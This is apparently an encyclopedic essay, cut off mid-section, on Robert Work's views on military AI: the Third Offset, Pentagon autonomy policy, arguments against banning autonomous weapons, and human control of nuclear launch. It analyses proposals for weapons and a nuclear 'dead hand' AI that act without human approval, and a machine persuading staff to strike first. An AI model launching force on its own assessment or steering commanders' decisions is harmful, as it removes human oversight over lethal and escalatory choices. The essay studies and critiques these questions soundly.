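# Robert Work on military AI and autonomous weapons: from the Third Offset to the National Security Commission on AI

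## The Third Offset and human–machine teaming, 2014–2017

Robert O. Work (born 1953) is a retired US Marine Corps colonel who, as US deputy secretary of defense from May 2014 to July 2017, put artificial intelligence at the centre of American planning for conventional war. According to *Robert Work*, a biography from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), he left the Marines in 2001 after 27 years, directed studies at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, and joined the Obama administration in 2009 as Under Secretary of the Navy. In 2013 he became chief executive of another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). There he and his colleague Shawn Brimley wrote *20YY*, a forecast of robotic warfare published in January 2014. He was later vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported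 in March 2021. That year he also published seven principles for using weapons with autonomous functions.

While in office, Work argued that the United States would lose its military lead over Russia and China unless it built AI and autonomy into its forces. He also repeatedly promised that American machines would not decide whom to kill, though he acknowledged that whether the country could keep that promise without falling behind depended partly on what its rivals built.

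### Why a third offset

In the Pentagon's sense, an offset strategy deters an opponent that has larger forces without matching them in number. In the First Offset, in the 1950s, the United States threatened to meet a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with battlefield nuclear weapons. The Second began in the mid-1970s, after the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear arms and that threat was no longer believable. It relied on precise conventional weapons and the "battle networks" that direct them. Work liked to explain a battle network with the Battle of Britain, in which radar and spotters detected the German bombers, commanders in underground posts decided where to concentrate the defenses, and fighters and anti-aircraft guns attacked.

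By 2015 Work thought the American advantage from the Second Offset was eroding. He explained why most fully at CNAS on 14 December that year, in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). Russia and China were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided weapons, Iran and Hezbollah could obtain the same technology, and the Pentagon had adapted slowly after fourteen years of war in the Middle East. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that Russian artillery hit them within minutes of their using the radio. In January 2017, in Eliason's *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (2017), he added that most American forces would be far from the fighting when a war began, and that Russia and China had invested heavily in cyber, electronic and anti-satellite weapons to disable American networks.

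If both sides can hit whatever they can find, the advantage should go to whoever finds and decides faster. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended putting AI and autonomous systems inside the battle network to gain that advantage. Its members believed the technology had reached a turning point but admitted they could not prove it.

Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, announced the Third Offset in November 2014. A year later, Work told a conference, as recorded in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, that the strategy would be a failure if people remembered it as "Bob Work's Third Offset Strategy", because such a strategy has to outlive the administration that starts it. This time he expected a temporary advantage over "fast followers" rather than a forty-year lead, because commercial firms were driving the technology and anyone could buy it.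 The funding was modest. In the Eliason interview, Work estimated it at about $25 billion for new demonstrations and development over fiscal years 2016 to 2018, in a department with a programme of about $600 billion a year.

### The forecast in *20YY* and the directive of 2012

Work and Brimley (2014) had already written in *20YY* that they expected unmanned and autonomous systems to play the central roles in warfare, for both the United States and its adversaries. They left the year unspecified in the title to avoid an argument about which decade this would happen in.

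Much of their case was about cost. Between fiscal years 2001 and 2012, compensation for each active-duty service member rose by 57 per cent. Even if growth fell back to its historical rate, they warned, personnel costs could take 46 per cent of the defence budget by 2021. Crewed ships and aircraft were also becoming more expensive. They argued that the force would therefore shrink just as the spread of guided weapons made its size important again, and that uncrewed machines would be the cheapest way to rebuild it.

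Work and Brimley also expected the cases in which humans must stay *in the loop* to "shrink over time". A human is in the loop when the machine waits for a human action before it goes on, and *on the loop* when the machine acts alone while someone watches and can stop it. They thought people would remain better than machines for a while in ambiguous situations that require context and judgement. But they wrote that engineers could already build a system that identifies and attacks some targets by itself in uncluttered surroundings, although Pentagon guidelines required a human in the loop for offensive lethal decisions.

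That is a stricter rule than the Pentagon had written in Directive 3000.09, issued on 21 November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the directive was the first policy that any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. In the definition that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduced at the time, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has already selected. A missile that homes in on a ship the commander chose is therefore semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it.

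Autonomous weapons in this sense existed well before the Third Offset. In his presentation *Ground Robotics*, Work's CNAS colleague Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which can fire by themselves with a human on the loop. He listed the Israeli Harpy, a drone that loiters until it detects a radar and then attacks it, as fully autonomous.

The directive did not ban any of these. Its central rule was that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Wittes, 2012, *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"*). The drafters did not use the phrase "in the loop", and they left room for much argument about what is appropriate.

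### The five building blocks

Work divided the Third Offset into five kinds of technology, which he went through one at a time in the CNAS speech.

*Learning machines* were for jobs with too much data or too little time for people. Work wanted software that would spot the early signs of an operation like Russia's in Crimea, where soldiers without insignia (the "little green men") had taken over before the West reacted. For speed, he pointed to Iron Dome, the Israeli air-defence system, which calculates which incoming rockets will land on empty ground and lets them fall. He also cited ARC and BLADE, two projects at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Until then, when an aircraft met an unfamiliar electronic signal, analysts had to study it after the aircraft returned; the projects were meant to find a countermeasure during the flight. Project Maven, which began under him in April 2017 and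 applied computer vision to drone video, was also a learning-machine programme.

*Human–machine collaboration* meant using computers to help people make decisions. Work's favourite example was the F-35, "a flying sensor computer" that fuses data from around the aircraft and shows the result inside the pilot's helmet. He was sure it would win wars even though an older F-16 could out-turn it.

Work used the term *assisted human operations* for wearable electronics, displays and perhaps exoskeletons for infantry, which he compared to a car's lane-departure warning. He distinguished these from "enhanced" operations, which would alter the soldier's body. He said that rivals were pursuing such enhancements and that this frightened the Pentagon. Discussing assisted operations at the Reagan forum in November 2015, he said "shame on us" if the first thing through a breach in ten years' time was not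 a robot.

*Human–machine combat teaming* pairs crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Army was already flying Apache helicopters with Gray Eagle drones, and the Navy had designed its P-8 patrol aircraft to work with the Triton drone. In March 2016 Work also cited the Air Force's "Loyal Wingman" idea, in which an F-16 without a pilot would fly beside an F-35.

The last item is harder to define because Work used two names for it. In the CNAS speech he introduced it as "network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons" that could keep working under jamming and cyber attack, and gave the example of a small guided bomb that the Pentagon was modifying to fly without GPS. When he summed up a few minutes later, he called the same item "autonomous weapons", as he had at the Reagan forum. The directive distinguishes between the two, and the bomb he described is semi-autonomous as long as a human picks its target.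 Work was probably just speaking imprecisely when he used the shorter name, but the distinction he blurred was the one that concerned his critics.

All five were to share one learning network. Work imagined seven missiles fired at a group of warships. One flies high, watches how the ships defend themselves and reports anything new. Software then suggests a change, and the human mission commander decides whether to reprogram the next seven missiles. Work conceded that many people in the Pentagon doubted they could build such a network or protect it.

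### The chess argument

Work's evidence that people and machines should fight together came largely from chess. He thought a 2005 tournament was a bigger deal than the 1997 defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by IBM's computer Deep Blue, which he said everybody thought was a big deal. Entrants in the 2005 tournament could use computers, and two amateurs with three ordinary PCs won the $20,000 prize against grandmasters and supercomputers. Chess players call such a pairing of human and computer a "centaur", in which the software advises and the human chooses the move (Freedberg 2015, *Centaur Army*). Kasparov's explanation was that human strategic guidance combined with a computer's "tactical acuity" had been overwhelming, as quoted in a report on the Reagan forum (Pellerin 2015).

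Work concluded from this that the Pentagon should use machines to help commanders make better and faster decisions, and should resist what he called a bias towards pure AI. He argued that automated systems run on algorithms built from old data, while a thinking enemy keeps changing its strategy.

He then added a political hypothesis that chess does not support. He suggested that authoritarian governments regard their own people as the weak link, so they would drift towards full automation, as the Soviet Union had when it planned a completely automated strike network. Americans who had grown up with both computers and democracy would beat them. When a reporter asked whether the human advantage would last, he said only that the United States had it at the start.

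One chess tournament is limited evidence for human–machine teaming in war. Chess players take turns, so a centaur loses no pieces while it thinks, but it might lose forces while deciding what to do in a missile exchange. The result also depended on the quality of chess software in 2005. Work himself gave a counterexample in Brussels in April 2016. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he said that Google's AlphaGo had just beaten a Go grandmaster in four games out of five, years earlier than he had expected. He used the victory to show that AI had arrived, but AlphaGo had no human partner, so its victory could equally suggest that humans would contribute less to a centaur's strength in the future.

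### Lethal authority

In the CNAS speech, Work had said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but immediately added that the United States would want a machine to protect it if it were attacked "at machine speeds". He made the best-known version of this promise at a Washington Post event on 30 March 2016. Pellerin (2016), in *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War*, quotes him as saying, "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision." He made one exception, for "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare".

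Jamming a radar seldom kills anyone directly, but the reason for the exception was speed, which applies to many other things in war. In Brussels a few weeks later, Work said that humans "will always be the ones who make decisions on lethal force, period", then immediately turned to missile defence. He said no person could sort out sixty incoming missiles, so the machine would have to do it. He ruled out a weapon that goes onto the battlefield, looks over a group of people and picks one to shoot.

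This left open what to do about a rival that made no such promise. David Ignatius, the columnist who chaired the March event, asked Work about this. According to Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef On Boosted Humans & Robot Weapons* (2016), Work "danced around" the question and talked about assisted and enhanced soldiers. He did say that authoritarian regimes might like weapons that act independently because such weapons keep power among a handful of leaders, according to a Washington Post story that ran in the Daily Herald as *The killer robot threat*. In the same story, he said the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" the problem.

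On 2 May, Work said at the Atlantic Council that the Pentagon was thinking of Iron Man, a human made stronger by a machine and still in control, according to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016). That same month he also asked a less reassuring question, which Scharre later quoted on a slide: "If our competitors go to Terminators," and the Terminators turn out to decide faster, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?"

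The pledge was therefore conditional almost from the beginning, though Work never said so explicitly. He did not say in any of these statements that the United States would keep humans in charge whatever its rivals did. He could be categorical because he expected the centaur to win, and he raised but did not answer the question of what to do if it started losing. The pledge was a policy statement based on that forecast, which is weaker than the moral rule that "period" suggests.

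### Kendall's objection

In August 2016 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, challenged the forecast at an Army conference in Virginia. He said that American forces take care not to kill civilians, and that enemies might worry less about this and so decide faster. He had recently seen an Israeli test in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret, aimed, and waited for a human to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots*. He said others would do it, and that the United States would be at "a fundamental disadvantage" if it did not. Kendall allowed that Work might be right for the moment that humans with machines decide better than machines alone, but he did not know "how long it will be true".

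Kendall also found it hard to say whether a human is in control when a missile searches a few hundred square metres, picks out an armoured vehicle and attacks it. He said that Pentagon policy required "meaningful human control", a phrase the directive does not use, and that defining it was not easy.

The Army leaders at the conference responded mostly by appealing to values. Patrick Murphy, the Army's under secretary, said that American soldiers protect people and would not compromise on that just because competitors did. General Dennis Via said there were still rules of war. Neither addressed Kendall's worry that keeping to those values might lose battles. General David Perkins came closer, pointing out that nobody can control an artillery shell once it leaves the barrel, even if a school bus drives in front of it. The Army deals with this by having trained people work out beforehand where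 civilians are likely to be and how often the weapon misses, and he said it could use the same process for weapons with far more autonomy. This reasonably answers the missile example, since a human can judge the search area before launch, but it is less helpful for the tank, where involving a human delays firing. A Pentagon spokesman afterwards insisted that Kendall had never proposed changing the policy.

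Work seems not to have replied to Kendall by name, but he repeated the case for human–machine battle networks to an Air Force audience on 21 September. In October he told the New York Times that in decisions over life and death "there will always be a man in the loop", a line Perlongo (2016) excerpted in *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*. His fullest answer is in the January 2017 interview with Eliason. He said machines might make the decisions in cyber defence, electronic warfare and probably missile defence, where attacks come too fast for people. In offensive action, he said, humans would always decide, and a robot might use lethal force "at the behest of the human". He did not think the United States would ever build a completely autonomous robot that kills, but he added that "30 years from now, they'll need to check in and see how this goes".

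The distinction between defence and offence defined the limits of the promise more clearly than speed had. But the tank in Kendall's example was returning fire, which is clearly defensive and also kills the people who shot first. Work did not discuss such a case.

Work was most exact about the human role in targeting in May 2017, at a conference at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that Breaking Defense covered in *War Without Fear* (2017). He said the Pentagon was "not going to design weapons that decide what target to hit", but a human would not have to pull the trigger each time. The launching force would give a weapon five permitted targets and an order of priority, and if the weapon could not find the fifth, it would dive into the sea or destroy itself. Such a weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive's definition, and the "man in the loop" of the previous October does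 his part before launch. Work added that a machine with general intelligence might one day choose targets for itself, but that the Pentagon did not want to pursue that "at this time".

In the same talk, Work confessed to what he called a sin against his profession: he was starting to believe that AI would change the fundamental nature of war, because he could not see how fear works when much of the fighting is between machines. *20YY*, which he wrote with Brimley, had called that nature immutable, and in the January interview he was still saying that technology changes war's character but not its nature. He was confident about competing with rivals who accept more risk, but he made no promises. "This is a competition," he said, and everyone would have to wait and see how it unfolded.

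The Department of Defense reissued *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) on 8 May 2017, two months before Work left office, with a note describing the changes as administrative, to update titles and references. The directive still required "appropriate levels of human judgment" and did not include Work's promise about lethal authority.

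## The case against banning autonomous weapons, 2019–2021

After he left office, Work argued against a treaty banning autonomous weapons, first as an individual and then as vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In April 2021 he also proposed principles for using such weapons. They would let a weapon choose its target and attack without anyone watching, provided a human had started the attack. This is hard to reconcile with the promises he made in 2016.

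### The campaign and its treaty

Human Rights Watch and about half a dozen other groups founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012. They took their case to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 125 member countries can block a draft treaty, as Zachary Fryer-Biggs explained in a 2021 feature for the Center for Public Integrity. By then, 30 countries backed a ban. The United States, Russia and Israel did not, and China supported a ban on using the weapons but not on developing or producing them.

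Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's coordinator, argued that machines lack compassion and cannot judge whether the risk to civilians is proportionate, as the law of war requires. She also argued that if a machine made a tragic mistake, it would be unclear whether to blame the person who launched it, the designer or the builder. She wanted a treaty requiring "meaningful human control over the use of force", which she believed would rule out fully autonomous weapons.

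### Work's attack and the replies

In August 2019 Work told an AI conference at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that the campaign was unethical and, he thought, immoral. His argument, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’*, had three premises:

1. The campaign defines its target as a weapon that chooses its own targets and operates without human direction or supervision. No such weapon exists, and it may not be technically feasible.
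2. Even if it were feasible, there is "absolutely no evidence that a western army, certainly the United States," would use it.
3. The proposed ban is so broad that it would also prohibit AI that helps analysts, artillery crews and pilots find the right target. Those aids would reduce friendly fire and civilian deaths.

He concluded that the campaigners were willing to sacrifice American troops and civilians "on the off chance that sometime in the future this weapon will exist". He thought an AI with a role in launching nuclear weapons would be much more alarming.

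Wareham agreed that the weapons did not exist yet but did not think this helped Work's case, since the campaign wanted a pre-emptive ban. She said that Work misunderstood the campaign's aim and that American policy commitments were no substitute for international law. An earlier remark by Work supports her last point. In March 2016 he hinted that American policy could change if the country faced a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", according to *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016).

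Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who was not a member of the campaign, agreed with Work that robot tanks and fighter jets were not the greatest danger. He worried about cheap swarming drones, which terrorists or ruthless regimes could use for mass slaughter once a national military had developed them. This makes the second premise largely irrelevant, because a Western army's restraint does not bind whoever gets the weapon next. Russell also thought it unreasonable to call people immoral for estimating the probability of misuse differently. He said it would be more logical for Work to propose treaty language that allowed the beneficial uses and prevented weapons of mass destruction. As far as Russell knew, Work had not proposed a way to do that.

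The first and third premises also conflict somewhat. If the campaign's definition is so narrow that no existing weapon meets it, a ban using that definition should not cover a computer that helps a pilot identify a tank. Work could fairly reply that diplomats might write a broader definition, since CCW members had not agreed on one. But that is a reason for careful drafting, which is roughly what Russell asked for.

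Whether an attack counts as autonomous depends on the definition used. In Libya in 2011, two British Tornado jets fired 22 Brimstone missiles in autonomous mode at a convoy of eight military vehicles, the Center for Public Integrity reported. The missiles' algorithms selected which vehicle each would hit. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the attack was still semi-autonomous if the crews had chosen the convoy.

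### "You've got to delegate to machines"

A few weeks after the speech, Work seemed to be asking for more delegation. In a September 2019 article by Fryer-Biggs for the Center for Public Integrity, Work asked when a human becomes an impediment in war at machine speed. He said a human could not keep up, "so you've got to delegate to machines".

The article introduced the remark by predicting three kinds of combat within a decade: defence against missiles flying several miles per second, attacks by self-directed drone swarms, and computers attacking one another. These are Fryer-Biggs's examples, but they overlap with the exceptions Work had made while in office. In Breaking Defense's *People, Not Tech* (2016), Work compared such cases to a car that brakes before its driver can react, and said that for those few seconds "you are out of the loop". People would decide beforehand how much the machine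 could do on its own.

So the 2019 remark was mostly a blunter version of his old exception. In the same article he said he knew of nobody in the military trying to remove humans entirely from lethal decisions, and that the weapons under development would attack only what people had authorized them to attack. But Fryer-Biggs reported that although the new systems still needed human approval to use lethal force, they would need only minor modifications to act without it.

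### A duty to pursue a hypothesis

When the NSCAI discussed its draft report in public in January 2021, Work said he expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than humans, and so to reduce the casualties and skirmishes caused by misidentified targets. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he said (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*).

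Work said that the United States had a duty to find out whether autonomous weapons were safer, which is a weaker claim than the headline might suggest. He did not say that it had a duty to use them, or that anyone had shown they were safer. A duty to find out is hard to object to if the research is safe and leaves the decision to deploy open, but it does not follow that a treaty would be wrong. A ban on development would stop much of the research, while a ban on use alone, which China said it favoured, would allow a good deal of it.

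Work had some grounds for the hypothesis. He cited Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, who had studied more than 1,000 incidents in Afghanistan that caused civilian casualties. In about half of them, the person deciding to attack had mistaken civilians for a lawful target. Work also cited the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. He blamed the overloaded commanders and thought better software for combining data might have prevented the shootdown.

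Both examples show that humans make terrible mistakes, but not that an autonomous weapon would make fewer. For the *Vincennes*, Work wanted a decision aid, which would leave a human to fire. He also relied on 2015 tests in which systems from Google and Microsoft labelled photographs with error rates below 5 per cent, against 5.1 per cent for people. Fei-Fei Li, who created the image collection used in those tests, did not regard them as proof that machines had surpassed humans at seeing. The Center for Public Integrity noted that in a later test in Singapore, a system that spent 0.000075 seconds on each image was right only 58 per cent of the time. Work wanted machines to be both faster and more accurate than people, but in that test, at least, speed greatly reduced accuracy.

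### The commission's four judgments

The NSCAI, which Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired, published its final report in March 2021. The chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, is the collective text of the commissioners, though much of the reasoning matches Work's. They reached four judgments:

1. Properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can be used lawfully, provided a human commander or operator authorises their use.
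2. The Pentagon's existing procedures can ensure that the United States fields safe and reliable weapons and uses them lawfully.
3. There is little evidence that American competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The commission does not support a global ban.

The third judgment rests partly on the secrecy of Russia and China, which had published nothing equivalent to Directive 3000.09, so the commissioners could not know what rules either country had. The commissioners also pointed to Russia's use of poorly performing robotic ground vehicles in Syria and to the Blowfish A3, a Chinese drone whose manufacturer advertises it as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. An advertisement is weak evidence, but if this one was accurate, it is harder to argue that the weapon the campaign worried about did not exist.

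The commissioners gave three main reasons for opposing a ban. First, countries had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and it might be impossible to write a clear one that did not restrict existing American forces too much. Second, no one could verify compliance, because a weapon's autonomy is in its software. Inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, and governments would be unlikely to let foreigners read it. Third, Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", and a treaty would mainly constrain countries that obey international law. The commissioners also argued that American and allied forces would find it harder to fight together if the allies joined a treaty and the United States did not.

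The verification argument is serious, but the commissioners did not apply it everywhere. They recommended seeking Russian and Chinese pledges to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, while admitting that nobody could verify those either. They thought such pledges might still be stabilising if each side preferred not to automate as long as the other held back. Much of the disagreement is about whether this is also true of conventional weapons, a question the chapter hardly discusses. The commissioners did leave open regulating specific technologies once verification became possible, and they recommended research on how to do it.

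Responding to the draft, Wareham said the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races", Dastin and Dave reported. A more detailed response in Just Security in March, drawing on the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), began by arguing that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. Someone who activates one does not choose the specific target, and so does not know exactly where or when it will strike, or whom it will kill. That makes it hard for them to make the legal judgments about civilians that the commission had left to humans. If the weapon learns what to attack, even its developers may be unable to explain what it will do.

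The response also reversed Work's phrase, suggesting that there might instead be a moral imperative to exclude autonomous weapons that target people. Such an exclusion would be much narrower than a total ban and would spare most of the weapons Work defended, which attack missiles, vehicles and ships. The ICRC's proposed limits would also not prevent the use of AI to support human decisions. This is a good answer to the third premise of Work's 2019 speech, at least for the ICRC's version of a treaty, but it does not solve the verification problem.

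### Seven principles and the weapons behind them

Work published his own proposal, CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, on 28 April 2021. He thought the Pentagon's directive was too vague about how a human decision to use a weapon relates to what the weapon does afterwards, and he approached the question through weapons the United States had already built.

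The CBU-105 is a guided dispenser that a plane drops over a group of vehicles. It releases 40 submunitions, called skeets, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle. American forces used the CBU-105 in Iraq in 2003. It is semi-autonomous under the directive because a human selects the group of vehicles, although no human selects the vehicle that each skeet hits. The skeets attack within seconds of release. Work pointed out that if a human had to approve every attack, 40 operators would each have to watch one skeet.

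The human would have known much less with the LOCAAS, a loitering weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. Its search area was more than 2,000 times the 1,500 by 500 feet that a CBU-105 can optimally cover. The tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high and grew with the area and length of the search. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

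Work gave Patriot and Aegis as his examples of autonomous weapons with a human on the loop. Their automatic mode is for raids large enough to overwhelm the operators, who can quickly take back control. That ability is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

Work's first four principles place duties on people. The first requires a responsible human chain of command to oversee any use of these weapons. Under the second, only humans may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, including by activating an autonomous weapon. Under the third, responsibility for using force can never pass to a machine. The fourth requires whoever authorises or operates the weapon to know enough about its performance, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present, to judge whether the attack is lawful. The seventh requires commanders to act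 on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving and to investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

The fifth and sixth principles are the permissive ones. Under the fifth, once a human has started a sequence intended to end in lethal force, the weapon may complete it "without further human oversight", within authorised limits that include area and time. The sixth defines appropriate human judgment, which the directive leaves undefined. A weapon meets the standard if it selects and attacks its target as part of a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. In-the-loop and on-the-loop control are therefore "discretionary, not mandatory", to be used when circumstances call for them.

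Work was right that the directive had never required either form of control, and the CBU-105 is a strong argument against requiring a human at every step. He also argued that such a rule might push commanders back to unguided weapons, which kill more bystanders. But the skeets are an easy case, because a human has just chosen the group and there is no time to intervene. A LOCAAS searching 62 square miles would give a human more time and more reason to intervene. In a note, Work himself quoted an ICRC report that called human supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements". His argument about 40 operators does not address those requirements for a weapon that searches for a long time.

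The sixth principle alone would not have stopped the LOCAAS, since a commander could launch one as part of a deliberate and lawful attack. The restraint would have to come from the fourth principle and the limits mentioned in the fifth, but Work did not say how large an area or how long a search would be too much. The commissioners were a little more specific, writing that a weapon operating for a long period in a city might need more frequent human authorisation than one underwater or in space.

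His history also weakens the first premise of the 2019 speech. In 1979 the Navy fielded CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that listened for submarines and released a torpedo at a hostile one. By Work's own account, it needed no further human oversight or intervention once activated. He could say that it was not independent of human direction, because people had placed it and decided what it should listen for. Under that definition, though, the weapon that "doesn't exist" is one that nobody directs at all, and Wareham was asking for more human control than placing a mine and setting what it listens for.

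Two weeks after Work's paper, the ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, called for new international rules on autonomous weapons (Tucker, 2021, *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*). The ICRC explained in its position paper that it was concerned that the weapons' effects are difficult to anticipate and limit (ICRC, 2021).

### Did Work change his mind?

As worded, the principles contradict the pledges Work made in office. He had promised a "man in the loop", but by 2021 this was optional, and the second principle explicitly covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, which he had ruled out in 2017. His 2016 exception for things faster than human reaction time also suggests that his position really changed. If "decision" had only ever meant switching the weapon on, it is not obvious why he needed the exception, since humans switch on missile defences too.

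The best evidence on the other side is an interview that Work gave while still deputy secretary, which Scharre published in *Army of None* (2018). Work described a missile fired 150 nautical miles at an area where sensors had found a Russian battalion. Nobody would know which vehicles it would destroy, and its programming might choose among tanks, artillery and infantry vehicles. He saw "no problem in that". Scharre then asked about loitering weapons that search for their own targets, and Work said he did not worry about those "at all". He said to "let the weapon decide" if the military was fairly sure there were no friendly forces in the area.

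In the same conversation Work insisted that a man or woman would always be in the loop making "the targeting decision". He meant the person who launches the weapon and specifies what kinds of target it may attack. This position is very close to the fifth and sixth principles, which he wrote years later. At the time he rejected any weapon with general intelligence that made all the decisions on its own, and he would reconsider only if rivals gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

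This reading can also explain the exception. A commander who fires at a battalion has decided to attack it, but a crew may put Aegis on automatic before there is anything to shoot at. Aegis then starts each engagement itself instead of only completing an attack that a human began.

Judging by the interview, Work's view of delegation probably changed much less than his wording. In 2016 he used "in the loop" to mean that a human takes part at the start. In 2021 he used it more strictly, to mean that the machine waits for a human, and he had probably never thought that should be compulsory. But people who heard him say "always" and "period" in 2016 could reasonably have believed that a human would approve each target. Work did not correct that impression in his best-known promises, and his 2017 example of a missile with five permitted targets was stricter than what he had told Scharre.

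In his interview with Scharre, Work did not say how uncertain a target's location could be before a human should no longer let the weapon search for it. His 2021 principles do not settle this either. They require limits on area and time, but whoever authorises the attack sets the numbers.

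## Human control of nuclear launch, 2019–2026

Work opposed a treaty on autonomous conventional weapons but wanted limits on AI in nuclear command. In an August 2019 speech attacking the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, he asked his audience to imagine an AI in a nuclear command system that "would launch on certain parameters". He called this far more alarming than any individual weapon. According to Breaking Defense, he also said the United States should work with Russia and China to ensure that none of them built a destabilising AI system. Since then the US government has promised several times to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, and in 2024 China agreed on the principle. Work also raised the danger in his speech that a machine could persuade a human to launch, which these commitments do much less to address.

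### A machine that launches and a machine that advises

In Work's example of the persuasive machine, software in a Chinese command centre in the Western Pacific assesses that the Americans look ready to attack and recommends that the staff strike first. A human still gives the order, but only because they believe the assessment. Work did not say whether the strike would be nuclear, but even a conventional one could start a war between two nuclear powers.

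The reporter, not Work, compared the launching machine to Perimeter, a Soviet system nicknamed Dead Hand. In the reporter's account, Perimeter would detect the seismic shocks of nuclear explosions, try to contact the country's leaders and, if nobody answered, send the launch order automatically. In other accounts, people have a larger role. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described three officers deep in a bunker who would fire small command rockets across the country to launch the remaining missiles. The deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a ‘Dead Hand’*, wrote that Soviet leaders were to activate the system only if they feared losing control of their forces. They also cited Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s and had recently said that Perimeter was functioning and had been improved.

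Perimeter only partly matches what Work feared. It was a way to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded, and it probably needed officers to act. Work spoke of a "predictive system", which would presumably launch on a forecast of an attack, so a false alarm could set it off much more easily.

In the same month as Work's speech, Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States build something closer to his nightmare. They argued that presidents had less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine missiles about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six. Under their plan, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI would then detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. Unlike Perimeter, it would act on "its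 own assessment of the inbound threat", so it would not necessarily wait for an explosion.

They also listed three alternatives: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on warning, and missiles placed near adversaries to put them under the same time pressure. They wrote that their main concern was not which option the United States chose. That October, Lowther (2019) acknowledged in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that most of the response had been critical, and added that their title had been deliberately provocative. The sceptics included the director of the Pentagon's AI centre, according to an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS.

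Their argument resembles Work's case for automating missile defence. But Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave Field a good reason not to extend that case to nuclear launch. Unlike a missile defence crew, a country whose weapons can survive a first strike has time to wait before retaliating. Horowitz added that no country has attacked another with nuclear missiles, so designers would have to train an early-warning algorithm entirely on simulated data.

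Lowther and McGiffin objected that relying on a second strike means accepting many American deaths in the first. That is true, but retaliating faster would not save those people. Automation would save them only if it deterred the attack.

### The commission's recommendation

In March 2021 the NSCAI proposed three steps in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*:

1. The United States should state clearly and publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
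2. The Pentagon should include that statement in its next Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which an administration sets out its nuclear policy.
3. The United States should press Russia, China and other nuclear powers to make similar statements. If neither Russia nor China agreed, it should organise an international campaign to condemn them.

The first two steps would not have changed American practice, because existing policy already required the president's explicit authorisation. The commissioners wanted a public statement because they thought it would make rivals less afraid of a surprise attack launched by an AI, and perhaps more willing to make the same pledge.

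They justified relying on unverifiable pledges by arguing that the nuclear powers faced "a classic prisoner's dilemma". A country confident that its rivals were not building risky launch systems would have less reason to build one itself.

The commissioners were describing what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back. Promises are more useful in this game than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that expects restraint from its rival has no reason to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can check should change nothing.

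Whether their reasoning works depends on why a country would automate its launches, and the Soviet case does not fit it well. According to Lowther and McGiffin, only the Soviet Union developed an automated system for commanding nuclear weapons, while the Americans insisted on keeping a human in the loop. The Soviet system, Perimeter, was meant for use if Soviet leaders could no longer command their forces. An American promise of human control would not have removed that fear, since a president could still order a strike on Moscow.

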